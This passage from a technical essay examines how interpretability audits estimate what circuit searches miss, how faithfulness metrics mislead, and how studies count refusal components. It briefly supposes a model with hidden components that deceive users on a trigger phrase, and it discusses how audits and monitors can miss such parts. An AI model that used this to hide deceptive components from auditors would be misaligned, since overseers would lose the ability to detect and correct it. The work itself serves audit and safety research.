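| 0.01 | 82% | 299 |

These limits ignore what the runs found. The singletons can tighten them, because a component with capture probability p is (1 − p)/(tp) times as likely to have no hits as exactly one, and this ratio falls as p rises. In terms of expected counts,

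f0 ≤ f1 × (1 − p) / (t × p)

Suppose 20 runs have found 30 components, four of them only once. This formula then gives an upper limit of 1.8 missing components if each run has at least a 0.1 chance of finding any given component, and about 20 if that minimum is 0.01. The cruder formula gives limits of 4 and 135. A cautious auditor would more than double the tighter limits, because a search expected to find nine components only once could by chance find just four that way.

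The table of hits can't be used to estimate a component's capture probability, p, because the components in it were easier to find. Twenty misses in a row show only that p is below 14%, with 95% confidence.

The definition of the behavior is a better source for the minimum probability of detection. Suppose a head counts if replacing its output lowers the refusal margin by at least 0.5 logits on average, and each run measures that effect on a random sample of prompts. A head exactly at the threshold should then pass in about half of the runs, and a stronger head should pass more often. If each run has at least a 50% chance of detecting any head that counts, five runs should miss at most about 3% of those heads.

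That argument assumes that a run is as likely to overestimate an effect as to underestimate it, which is false if a head matters only on rare prompts. For example, a head with an effect of 5 logits on one prompt in ten and none on the others has an average effect of 0.5 logits, but only 41% of five-prompt runs would include a prompt where it has any effect. Gradient-based searches offer no such minimum, because they don't measure the effect in the definition. The runs also have to be independent. If all 20 use the same 50 prompts, they may all miss the same head.

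### A complete list of candidates

An auditor with a full list of a model's heads knows that the mechanism can't include more heads than the list does. If a search has flagged 30 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-4B, it has missed at most 1,122, or 97% of the mechanism. This limit needs no assumptions, but it is too high to be useful.

Eren, Chao and colleagues (2012) combined such a cap with the usual estimators in *Estimating the Richness of a Population*. They studied stone tools made in the Great Lakes region more than 10,000 years ago. They classified the tools' edges by four attributes, one with four possible values and three with three each, so there could be at most 108 classes. At the Udora site, they had found 37 classes, 15 of them once and three twice. Chao's formula gave an estimated total of 74.5 classes, with a 95% interval from 47 to 184, so the upper end of the interval was well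 above the possible maximum.

The usual interval assumes that the logarithm of the number missing follows a normal distribution. Eren and colleagues cut that distribution off at the largest number that could be missing, which was 71 at Udora. The new interval for the total ran from 46 to 104. The estimate of the total stayed at 74.5, because a cap of 108 gives no information about which lower totals are more likely.

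The cap helps only when it is close to the estimate. At another site, where the estimate was 33, the cap only lowered the top of the interval from 63 to 62. An auditor who estimates that a behavior involves 40 heads will gain almost nothing from knowing that the model has 1,152. The new interval still describes the uncertainty in Chao's minimum, so the guaranteed upper limit on the number of classes at Udora is 108, not 104.

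### Testing a random sample of the rejects

A complete list is more useful because the auditor can draw a random sample from it. Lawyers do this after software has sorted a large collection of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones. They read a random sample of the documents marked irrelevant and count how many are actually relevant.

In an invented example, a search covers 4,065 features, the number that Kendiukhov traced in the cell-biology model. It flags 200 of them and rejects the other 3,865. An auditor picks 300 of the rejects at random and tests each one with more inputs than the search used and with direct ablation instead of a gradient estimate. None of the 300 is part of the behavior's mechanism.

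If 1% of the rejects belonged, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the rejects belong. That is at most about 39 features, which means the search found at least 200 of 239, or 84%. When a sample contains no hits, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this limit.

One hit in the sample would have raised the limit to about 61 missing features and lowered the share guaranteed to have been found to 77%. With two hits, the limit would have been 81 features and the guaranteed share 71%. The work is manageable, since 300 tests would take about 1.3 hours on a laptop as fast as Kendiukhov's, or 13 hours with ten times as many cells per test.

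Unlike Chao's formula, this test doesn't depend on how hard the missing components were for the original search to find. Because the sample is random, a feature with a capture probability of zero in that search is as likely to be sampled as any other reject. If the auditor instead picked the 300 rejects with the clearest descriptions, the result would apply only to features with clear descriptions.

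The guarantee is much weaker for small mechanisms. If the search had flagged only 20 features, the same clean sample would still be consistent with about 40 missed ones, and the auditor could promise only that the search had found at least a third of the total. To promise 90%, the auditor would have to test about 2,550 of the 4,045 rejects and find no missed features, and at that point it would be simpler to test them all.

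Errors in either test also loosen the limit. If 40 of the 200 flagged features are false positives, the guaranteed share falls from 84% to 80%. If the close test detects only 80% of real components, the auditor must divide the 1% limit by 0.8, which raises the maximum number of missing features from 39 to about 48.

Some components will be missed however large the sample is. A close test that ablates one feature at a time will reject a feature that has a working backup. The list also leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to learn and the 543 latents that Kendiukhov skipped because they were rarely active. A feature that matters only on prompts outside the auditor's pool will look irrelevant too. The limit also applies to the number of features rather than their importance, so one of the 39 could be the most important.

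### Counting what the search really tested

Geneticists sometimes measure a screen's coverage without using its hits. *Probability of phenotypically detectable protein damage by ENU-induced mutations* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2018) did this for a large database of mutant mice. Researchers had given male mice a chemical that causes mutations, bred their descendants, and determined which mutations each descendant carried. They therefore knew which genes they had mutated, whether or not the mice showed any defect.

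A mutation in a gene doesn't always disable it, so the researchers also had to estimate how often mutations do. They used 1,586 mutations in genes that mice are known to need for survival. When each parent carries one copy of such a mutation, a quarter of their offspring should inherit two copies. If the mutation disables the gene, few or none of those offspring will survive to weaning. Mutations that should have destroyed the protein caused detectable damage only 61% of the time. The figure was 17% for mutations that a popular prediction program rated "probably damaging" and 4.5% for those it rated "probably benign".

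From these figures, one can calculate the chance that a screen really tested a gene. If a gene has several mutations, each present in two copies in at least one mouse, and their chances of causing damage are d1, d2 and so on, then

chance of a real test = 1 − (1 − d1)(1 − d2)…

A gene with three "probably damaging" mutations has only about a 43% chance of having really been tested. Wang and colleagues added up the chances for all genes and estimated that the 119,452 mutations in the database had damaged 33.7% of mouse genes in at least one mouse and 24.6% in at least three. A screen of all these mice would have left about two thirds of the genes untested, even if every gene it found had turned up many times.

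An auditor can do the same for a circuit. Ablating a component counts as a test only if the component was active on some of the prompts, the replacement changed its output, and the measurement was precise enough to detect an effect at the threshold. The ablations in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities would have failed the second condition, because the replacement values, taken from questions about other countries, were nearly the same as the originals. In the cell-biology model, Kendiukhov tested 4,065 of the 4,608 latents, or 88%. If each test had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the coverage would be 79%.

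The expected fraction missed would then be about 21%, if the search tested the behavior's components as thoroughly as the others. That assumption is doubtful for deception, because the untested latents are the ones that are rarely active. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on it has to treat every untested component as one the search may have missed.

Some components are hard to test because removing them does too much damage. Wang and colleagues estimate that mice need 34% of their genes to survive to weaning. If removing a gene kills a mouse before then, researchers can't test whether the gene also affects its immune system. Similarly, if ablating a head makes a model produce gibberish, the auditor can't tell whether the head also contributes to refusal. Partial damage may help. Among mutations that let mice survive in normal numbers, those in essential genes were more likely than others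 to cause a defect in one of the researchers' other tests. An auditor could likewise replace only part of a head's output.

### Planting known components

The auditor can also plant components and see how many of them the search finds. Software testers call this error seeding. Suppose they plant 20 faults in a program, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 genuine faults. The reviewers seem to catch 75% of faults, so the program probably had about 40 genuine ones. Since 20 is a small sample, their true rate could be as low as 54%, which would mean about 55 genuine faults. The calculation works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the genuine ones.

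*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents 86 small transformers with planted circuits. Most are based on short programs that a tool called Tracr converts directly into a transformer's weights. A converted transformer contains exactly the intended circuit, but most of its weights are zero, unlike those of an ordinary transformer. The researchers therefore trained a new transformer to imitate each converted one. During training, they replaced the activation of a component in the new transformer with its value from another input, made the same change in the converted one, and penalized any difference between the outputs. They also replaced the activations of components meant to be outside the circuit, and penalized any effect on the output. Without this second penalty, those components ended up influencing the output.

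*MIB* includes a network of this type, trained on the name task. Its scores measure how well each search method ranks the connections. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should average 0.5. A score of 0.81 means the method ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen other connection 81% of the time.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching averaged over several points (two versions) | 0.81 and 0.71 |
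| Plain attribution patching (three ablation types) | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Learning which connections to switch off | 0.74 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of one connection at a time | 0.28 |

The last result is strange, because exact patching measures what attribution patching approximates, and exact patching was the best method for the same task in GPT-2. *MIB* suggests that exact patching, which is slower, may have done worse because it had fewer examples, and notes that testing connections separately can fail to predict the effect of removing several. Either way, a method's performance on a planted circuit can be a poor guide to its performance on a natural one.

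These scores don't give the fraction missed, which also depends on the auditor's threshold. The closest figure for a natural model comes from the CircuitKIT comparison, where the best searches recovered 9 or 10 of 15 known heads, though that list is probably incomplete.

Planted circuits resemble natural ones in some ways. Gupta and colleagues found that the weights of their networks had nearly the same distribution as those of ordinarily trained transformers. When they removed the components that ACDC had rejected, the change in accuracy was also more like that in ordinary networks than that in the Tracr versions. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) relies on this resemblance for its benchmark of 84 of these circuits. An AI agent receives each circuit and has to explain what its parts do, so the benchmark doesn't test whether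 the agent can find them.

The differences probably matter more for estimating what a search misses. That benchmark labels only 163 components in its 84 circuits, about two per circuit. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and each perform only one task. Their training also produced a clear gap between the effects of components inside and outside the circuit. Natural networks have many borderline components, which searches find in some runs and miss in others.

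The networks can also be unnaturally difficult. Their gradients were very small, which may explain why plain attribution patching did badly in Gupta and colleagues' comparison. When the researchers replaced components' values with zeros rather than with averages or values from other inputs, some components outside the planted circuit affected the output. The right answer therefore depends partly on the type of ablation, even when the circuit is planted.

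### Planted features

Planted tests of sparse autoencoders do measure recall, and most of the figures are low. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct number of active features, which is more information than a real network provides.

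When every feature was equally common, one type of autoencoder, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, even though each explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK, for example, found only three features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in language models. The most common was active in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, so the fraction missed was between 57% and 93%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, so this score did not reflect how many more features TopK had recovered.

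Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test, *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to be active together, and many are arranged in hierarchies, so that a feature for "golden retriever" can be active only when the feature for "dog" is. The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, because real autoencoders probably have fewer latents than the model has features. If each latent represents one feature, it must miss at least 75% of them. None of the autoencoder types they tested was perfect, even by measures that allow for the smaller size.

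The artificial data reproduced several patterns known from real models, which makes the test more credible. For instance, the autoencoders whose latents best matched the true features were relatively poor at reconstructing the activations. The test still assumes that features are directions that add together, which may not be true of language models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder that fails under these favorable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument about circuits. If they are right, planted tests can show that a search is bad but not that it is good. A search that misses 10% of an easy planted circuit may miss far more of a natural mechanism, so 10% isn't an upper limit on what the search misses there.

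To set an upper limit, the auditor needs planted components that are at least as hard to find as the real ones. The auditor could make these by artificially weakening strong components that are already known. If replacing a head's entire output lowers the refusal margin by 2 logits, replacing a quarter of it might lower the margin by about 0.5. The auditor could adjust the fraction until the average effect equaled the threshold, then count how often the search flags the weakened head. Repeating this for 20 heads would give an evidence-based value for the minimum capture probability, though only for components that resemble those heads.

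### Limiting the chance of meeting something new

Software testers can put an upper limit on a different quantity, the chance that a user will meet an unknown defect, with fewer assumptions. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas estimate this chance by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. They prove that this estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true chance.

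A limit that holds on average can be too low in a particular case. In one simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, 25 reports gave an average estimate of 29.3%, compared with a true average of 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the truth in only 53% of the simulated samples, and in 89% when there were 100 reports. An auditor who wants 95% confidence has to add a margin for sampling error. Such margins exist for any population of defects, and they shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of reports.

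No comparable margin exists for the number of defects. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain why the chance of meeting something new is much easier to estimate. They show that its expected value depends almost entirely on the expected numbers of things seen once, twice and so on, and that the rest shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. For example, 1,000 neurons that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of being flagged would add only 0.01 to the number of new neurons expected in the next run, but would raise the total from 30 to 1,030.

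The more useful limit depends on what the auditor wants to claim. A low chance of encountering an unknown component is reassuring if future prompts resemble those in the audit, but much less so if someone is deliberately looking for unusual prompts that make the model misbehave.

The limit on new defects also applies only to the program as it is now. One defect can keep users from reaching others. If the sign-in screen crashes for 30% of users, those users never reach any faults in the screens that follow. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their estimate covers such hidden defects automatically, since the users who could meet them can't outnumber those who meet the defect that hides them. But once many people have reported the crash, it no longer counts as a singleton and adds nothing to the estimate. Repairing it could then expose 30% of users to faults that the estimate didn't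 include. Removing the components behind a harmful behavior can have the same effect, because backups may become active only afterward. An auditor who has removed components therefore needs to collect new data from the altered model and recalculate the limit.

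## Measuring the share of the behavior left unexplained

The share of components that a search has missed can differ greatly from the share of the behavior it leaves unexplained. Suppose 40 components produce a model's refusals. Ten of them contribute 8% of the effect each, and the other thirty together contribute the remaining 20%. A search that finds only those ten misses 75% of the components but leaves only 20% of the effect unexplained.

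The smaller number isn't always the reassuring one. If the refusal margin is 5 logits, the ten strong components supply 4 of them and the other thirty supply 1. After the auditor disables the ten, the margin is still 1 logit, and a model that always picks the higher-scoring answer still refuses every time. If the behavior were deception, the auditor would have removed 80% of the effect without changing a single answer. The number that matters depends on the question:

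| What the auditor wants to know | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation cover what the model usually does? | Share of the effect missed |
| Will disabling the found components stop the behavior? | The behavior itself, with all of them disabled |
| Could further training or an odd prompt revive it? | Number of components missed |
| Would a monitor on the found components catch every case? | Number missed, and their largest effect on any one prompt |

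Real networks are uneven in much the same way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) draws graphs of how a model computes a single answer and then prunes them. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes but loses only 20% of the behavior explained. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, can reconstruct part of a language model's output.

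### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues defined both scores in their 2022 study of the name task in GPT-2 small. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average margin, the right name's score minus the wrong name's. To measure F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is right but keeps the grammar. F(M) was 3.56 logits, and F(C) for the circuit of 26 heads was within 0.46 of that, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%.

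Faithfulness can't reveal a second circuit that does the same job, so the researchers added a test of completeness. It removes the same subset K from the circuit and from the whole model, and compares what is left:

incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The score should be small for every K. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a task and the auditor has found only one, which is perfectly faithful. If K is that entire circuit, removing it leaves nothing in the auditor's version, but the model still does the task with the other circuit, so the score is large.

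A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They drew some at random, removed whole classes of heads that do the same job, and built others greedily, adding one node at a time to maximize the score. The random subsets and whole classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original margin (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence), so testing only random subsets would have missed the evidence that the circuit was incomplete.

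They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the eight backup heads and the two heads that work against the right name, so it lacked at least ten of the 26. Its margin came within 0.1 logits of the whole model's, closer than the full circuit's did, probably because leaving out the opposing heads raised the margin and made up for other losses. Removing whole classes of heads showed that this circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search gave both circuits similarly large scores.

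Some later work uses an easier version of the test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* removes the whole circuit and measures how much of the behavior survives:

completeness = (F(M without C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

F(∅) is the margin with everything ablated, and a perfect circuit has a completeness score of 0. On a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. But this completeness score is Wang and colleagues' test with only one subset, K = C, which means removing the whole circuit. It would detect an entirely separate second circuit but could easily miss one that shares parts with the first.

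### How the scores depend on the measurement

The figure of 87% came from one set of choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied those choices and got scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit. Replacing outputs with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every position in the sentence, instead of only at the positions specified by the circuit's definition, also lowered the score.

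The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 logits, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 138%. Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

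Testing a circuit by its connections instead of its heads can raise or lower the score. In Miller and colleagues' tests of the name circuit, ablating the unselected connections instead of the unselected heads raised it substantially. Makou and colleagues found the opposite. In their largest model, the connections common to all five conditions got about 12% of answers right on their own, and about 97% when every other connection leaving the same components was included. An auditor could therefore report a remainder of 88% or 3% for what looks like the same list.

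The ablation type matters as much. Makou and colleagues' circuits in the three largest models worked well when ablation replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but almost never when it replaced them with zeros. When it used averages, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across all five models.

Part of the disagreement is about what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network, built from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which don't vary between inputs. Setting it to zero (zero ablation) destroys that information, whereas taking its value from another input (resampling) changes nothing. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* makes the same point about any part of a circuit whose output is constant. Miller and colleagues found that the results of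 three search methods exactly matched the circuit that resampling requires, but seemed to contain mistakes when compared with the circuit that zero ablation requires.

*MIB*, the benchmark described earlier, avoids judging a method by one circuit of one size. It measures faithfulness as

f = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and then averages the distance between f and 1. Zero is the best score. On the name task in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching scored 0.03 when it searched with values from counterfactual prompts and 0.29 when it searched with averages. Random circuits scored 0.75. The first result has an advantage, because the benchmark also uses counterfactual prompts for the evaluation. Searching for whole nodes instead of connections gave 0.38. This doesn't contradict Makou and colleagues, since *MIB* counts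 every connection leaving a node toward the circuit's size, which makes circuits of whole nodes large.

*MIB* also reports the average of f itself, which rewards a method for finding components that help the behavior. The distance from 1 is more useful to an auditor because it penalizes a circuit that outperforms the model as well as one that falls short. For example, a circuit for deception that omits the components that suppress deception should not score higher for deceiving more often than the model does.

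### When a better circuit gets a worse score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported that, even when the method is fixed, the circuit with the smaller remainder is often not the better one. The paper compared pairs of circuits of equal size and gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness was how closely the circuit's probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts, measured by KL divergence. The behavioral score was how often, on 100 other prompts, the circuit gave the model's own answer, mistakes included (or, for one task, a valid answer). A pair was misranked if the circuit with the better behavioral score had the worse faithfulness.

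The behavioral test always replaced the values of excluded connections with values from other prompts. To measure faithfulness, the researchers also tried averages and zeros. They tested GPT-2 small on three tasks (predicting names, later years and acronyms), a four-layer model on completing Python documentation, and ten of the small InterpBench transformers with planted circuits.

In their first experiment, which involved no search, they took the known circuit for each task and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others, keeping the circuit's size fixed. When faithfulness was measured using values from other prompts, it misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits in the four ordinary tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% in the planted ones. Using zeros instead often gave much worse results. On the year task, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and in the misranked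 pairs the circuit with the higher faithfulness score gave 25.5 percentage points fewer valid answers on average. In one planted model, 72% of the edited circuits scored higher than the true circuit, even though they reproduced the model's answers less well, by an average of 61 points.

The second experiment used circuits that four search methods had found, with 30 random seeds per method and task. These are the shares of misranked pairs in the four ordinary tasks:

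| Search method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Across all four methods, the rates were 18%, 28% and 41%. In the planted models, they were 9%, 12% and 29%. Changing the formula for faithfulness didn't help much. When the values came from other prompts, two alternative formulas, based on the scores or probabilities of the right answers, misranked 16% and 18% of pairs in the ordinary tasks.

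Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to replacing the signals that a circuit's components receive from outside it. The replacement changes what the components compute, and it disrupts some circuits less than others for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections, typically 17 connections, was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some corrections could be due to luck, though the check on new prompts makes this less likely.

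When components were ablated with values from other prompts, most of the errors were small. In the first experiment, the median loss on the ordinary tasks was one percentage point, and only 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs lost five points or more. A one-point difference on 100 prompts could easily disappear with another sample. The two scores also measure different things, since a tiny change in probability can flip a close answer while a larger change elsewhere flips nothing. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can also match the model's answers without being its real mechanism. But the losses under zero ablation are too large for these reasons to explain. An auditor choosing between two lists of components should compare the answers they produce as well as their faithfulness, and should avoid zero ablation.

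### What feature-based methods leave over

Feature-based methods leave something unexplained even before anyone looks for a circuit, because the features don't fully reproduce the activations. The difference is the reconstruction error. Circuit studies now often use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input, so they can replace the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones.

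The usual measure of the error is

fraction of variance unexplained = average squared error / average squared distance of the outputs from their mean

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gives figures for Qwen3-8B. Its transcoder has 32,768 latents in each of 36 layers and uses 360 of them per token. It leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32% for the older standard design, which used 452 latents per token. The middle layers are the hardest to explain. A version that gave every layer the same number of active latents left more than 40% unexplained in layers 15 to 19 and less than 4% in the last layer. The paper's new method improved those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 points. These figures exclude tokens with extreme activations, nearly all of which are the first token of a text.

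Transcoders' errors accumulate when they replace all of a model's MLP blocks at once. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original model 50% of the time, excluding easy cases where the model was more than 80% confident.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back what the substitute misses. Their attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, plus error nodes for the difference between each block's real output and its reconstruction. With the error nodes included, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. But error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph can show that an error influenced the answer without showing what produced the error.

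Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the answer that runs from the prompt's tokens through features rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score, which is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness, is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. Zhuo and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. The scores can differ this much because the explained shares multiply along a chain, so five steps that are each 90% explained leave only about 59% explained from end to end. An auditor who quoted only the completeness score would suggest that about 10% is unexplained, when about 38% of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes.

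Neither score covers everything the graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so their graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Even a graph with no error could therefore omit the components that determine the attention patterns. For example, if a model refuses a request because some heads attend to a dangerous word, the graph would not show how those heads selected that word.

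Using neurons avoids reconstruction error because they are the model's own parts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph with all the neurons has a replacement score of 1. With only 10 to 100 active units, one public set of transcoders scored higher than neurons, but another type did not. Dropping neurons to keep a graph small also leaves some of the behavior unexplained, but the auditor can list the dropped neurons and test a random sample of them. An error node, by contrast, may combine any number of missing features into one term.

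Error terms can also make a circuit look more faithful than its features alone are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared neurons with autoencoder features and, as is usual, included an error term in the circuit if its estimated importance was high enough. An auditor should report faithfulness with and without the error terms.

### Does a small remainder make counting unnecessary?

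If the found components account for 99% of a behavior, it may seem pointless to count the rest. The argument has a precise version. Suppose that the components' effects simply add together, that they all push in the same direction, and that a component must supply at least 0.5% of the effect to count. A remainder of 20% then leaves room for at most 40 missing components, and a remainder of 1% for at most two:

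components missed ≤ remainder / smallest effect that counts

This upper limit would require no assumption about capture probabilities, but it fails for Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit for the name task. That circuit left a remainder of 0.1 logits, or 2.8% of the margin. Every head in their full circuit had an effect of at least 1% of the margin, if only when certain other heads were off. The formula therefore allows at most two missing heads, but the simpler circuit lacked at least ten. Heads that oppose the behavior can cancel the effects of heads that help it, and backup heads may contribute little until something else fails.

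The share of the effect a circuit leaves unexplained may not match the share of components it misses, even when no component opposes the behavior. For example, a circuit might include only one of the two heads involved in refusal. If the heads are redundant, so that either is enough for refusal, the circuit leaves none of the effect unexplained, although it has missed half of the mechanism. If refusal needs both heads, the circuit leaves all of the effect unexplained. It leaves 50% unexplained, matching the share of components missed, only when each head separately adds half of the effect. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues call these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. An auditor can't convert a share of the effect into a share of the components without knowing which arrangement the network uses.

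The argument is stronger when a further search of the rest of the network finds nothing, as in the experiment from *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* described earlier. The circuits removed in that experiment had a faithfulness of at least 85%, so up to 15% of the behavior was unexplained. Even if no second compact circuit accounts for that part, a hundred weak components may together produce it, and they may affect whether further training could revive a behavior.

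A remainder also describes only the inputs on which the auditor measured it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the error terms in an attribution graph are specific to each input, so the substitute model behaves like the original only on the prompt for which the researchers built it. An average over many prompts still describes only those prompts. Suppose 20 components make a model deceive users whenever a certain phrase appears, and none of the audit's prompts contains it. The components the search found could explain 100% of the model's behavior on those prompts even if it had missed all 20.

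Reporting the remainder for each prompt, and not only the average, lets the auditor estimate how often it is large among prompts like those sampled. If the remainder is below 10% on all 500 prompts chosen at random from a pool, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it exceeds 10% on at most about 0.6% of the pool, which could still be about 6,000 prompts in a pool of a million.

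## Applying the estimates to refusal and deception

Several research groups have counted the parts of a language model that produce refusal. Their counts range from one to 2,538, and none estimated how many parts it had missed. The parts that produce deception are harder to count because deception may not be a single behavior.

### From one refusal direction to thousands of features

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations determines whether it refuses a request. If so, the auditor's list would have one entry. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cone-shaped regions of up to five dimensions in which directions generally control refusal, so an auditor would have to count dimensions instead of directions.

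Wollschläger and colleagues also found several directions that seem to work independently, in the sense that changing one barely affects how strongly the others appear in the model's activations. Directions found later in the search had less effect. The model may have only a few of them, or each new search may be harder because it has to avoid everything found before. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out undiscovered regions, so their count is a minimum.

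Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether different kinds of refusal use different directions. They compared 11 kinds, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer, and of tasks the model can't do. Directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, while directions from separate samples of the same kind mostly had a similarity of 0.95 or more. The differences are therefore real, but there are 11 directions because the researchers chose 11 categories. Adding any of the directions made the model refuse more in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal.

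To explain this, they ranked the 16,384 features of an autoencoder by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each kind of refusal. They report that between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. That can't be right, because their tables show some pairs of lists sharing only 731 to 787 features. The overlap is still large, but some of it may arise because most of the lists used the same harmless prompts for comparison. The lists don't show how many features cause refusal, because each has 1,000 entries regardless of how many do.

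Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, did look for features with a causal effect. They found 2,538 in a small Gemma model and 110 in Llama 3.1 8B, partly because the search considered many more candidates in Gemma. Of these, 1,656 of the Gemma features and 77 of the Llama features were inactive on the prompts for which the search had picked them, yet removing them made the lists much less effective. These features probably become active only when others stop working, like the backup heads described earlier. A search limited to active features would have missed 65% of the Gemma list and 70% of the Llama list, however many times the auditor repeated it.

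*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a far lower number. Out of 32,768 features, it identifies seven as the main components of a refusal direction, and these respond to things like hedging, politeness and apology. Only one of the seven causes refusal, by producing the word that opens it, so the count drops from seven to one if a feature must cause refusal rather than just accompany it. Measuring complete answers might show that some of the other six also have a causal role.

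Whole attention and MLP blocks are the coarsest unit. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for the blocks that build up one refusal direction in each of four models. Between 10 and 13 blocks, or 28% to 48% of those they considered, had 88% to 101% of the effect of the full set. They broke ties between equally good blocks at random, and a core of 8 to 12 blocks appeared every time. In two of the models, the blocks left off the list still had a noticeable effect. Siu and colleagues say they were looking for a sufficient set, which needn't include everything that takes part.

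| Year | Count | What the researchers counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | Directions that control refusal | Arditi and colleagues |
| 2025 | Up to 5 | Dimensions of a cone of such directions | Wollschläger and colleagues |
| 2025 | 110 and 2,538 | Features with a causal effect, pooled over many prompts | Prakash and colleagues |
| 2026 | 11 | Directions, one for each kind of refusal | Joad and colleagues |
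| 2026 | 10 to 13 | Blocks that suffice to build one direction | Siu and colleagues |
| 2026 | 7, or 1 | Features that accompany refusal, or cause it | *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* |

The studies in the table used different units, models and definitions, so a higher count in one doesn't mean that another missed something, and together the counts don't form a discovery curve that is still rising. The table does show that "we found the refusal mechanism" means very little unless the auditor names the unit.

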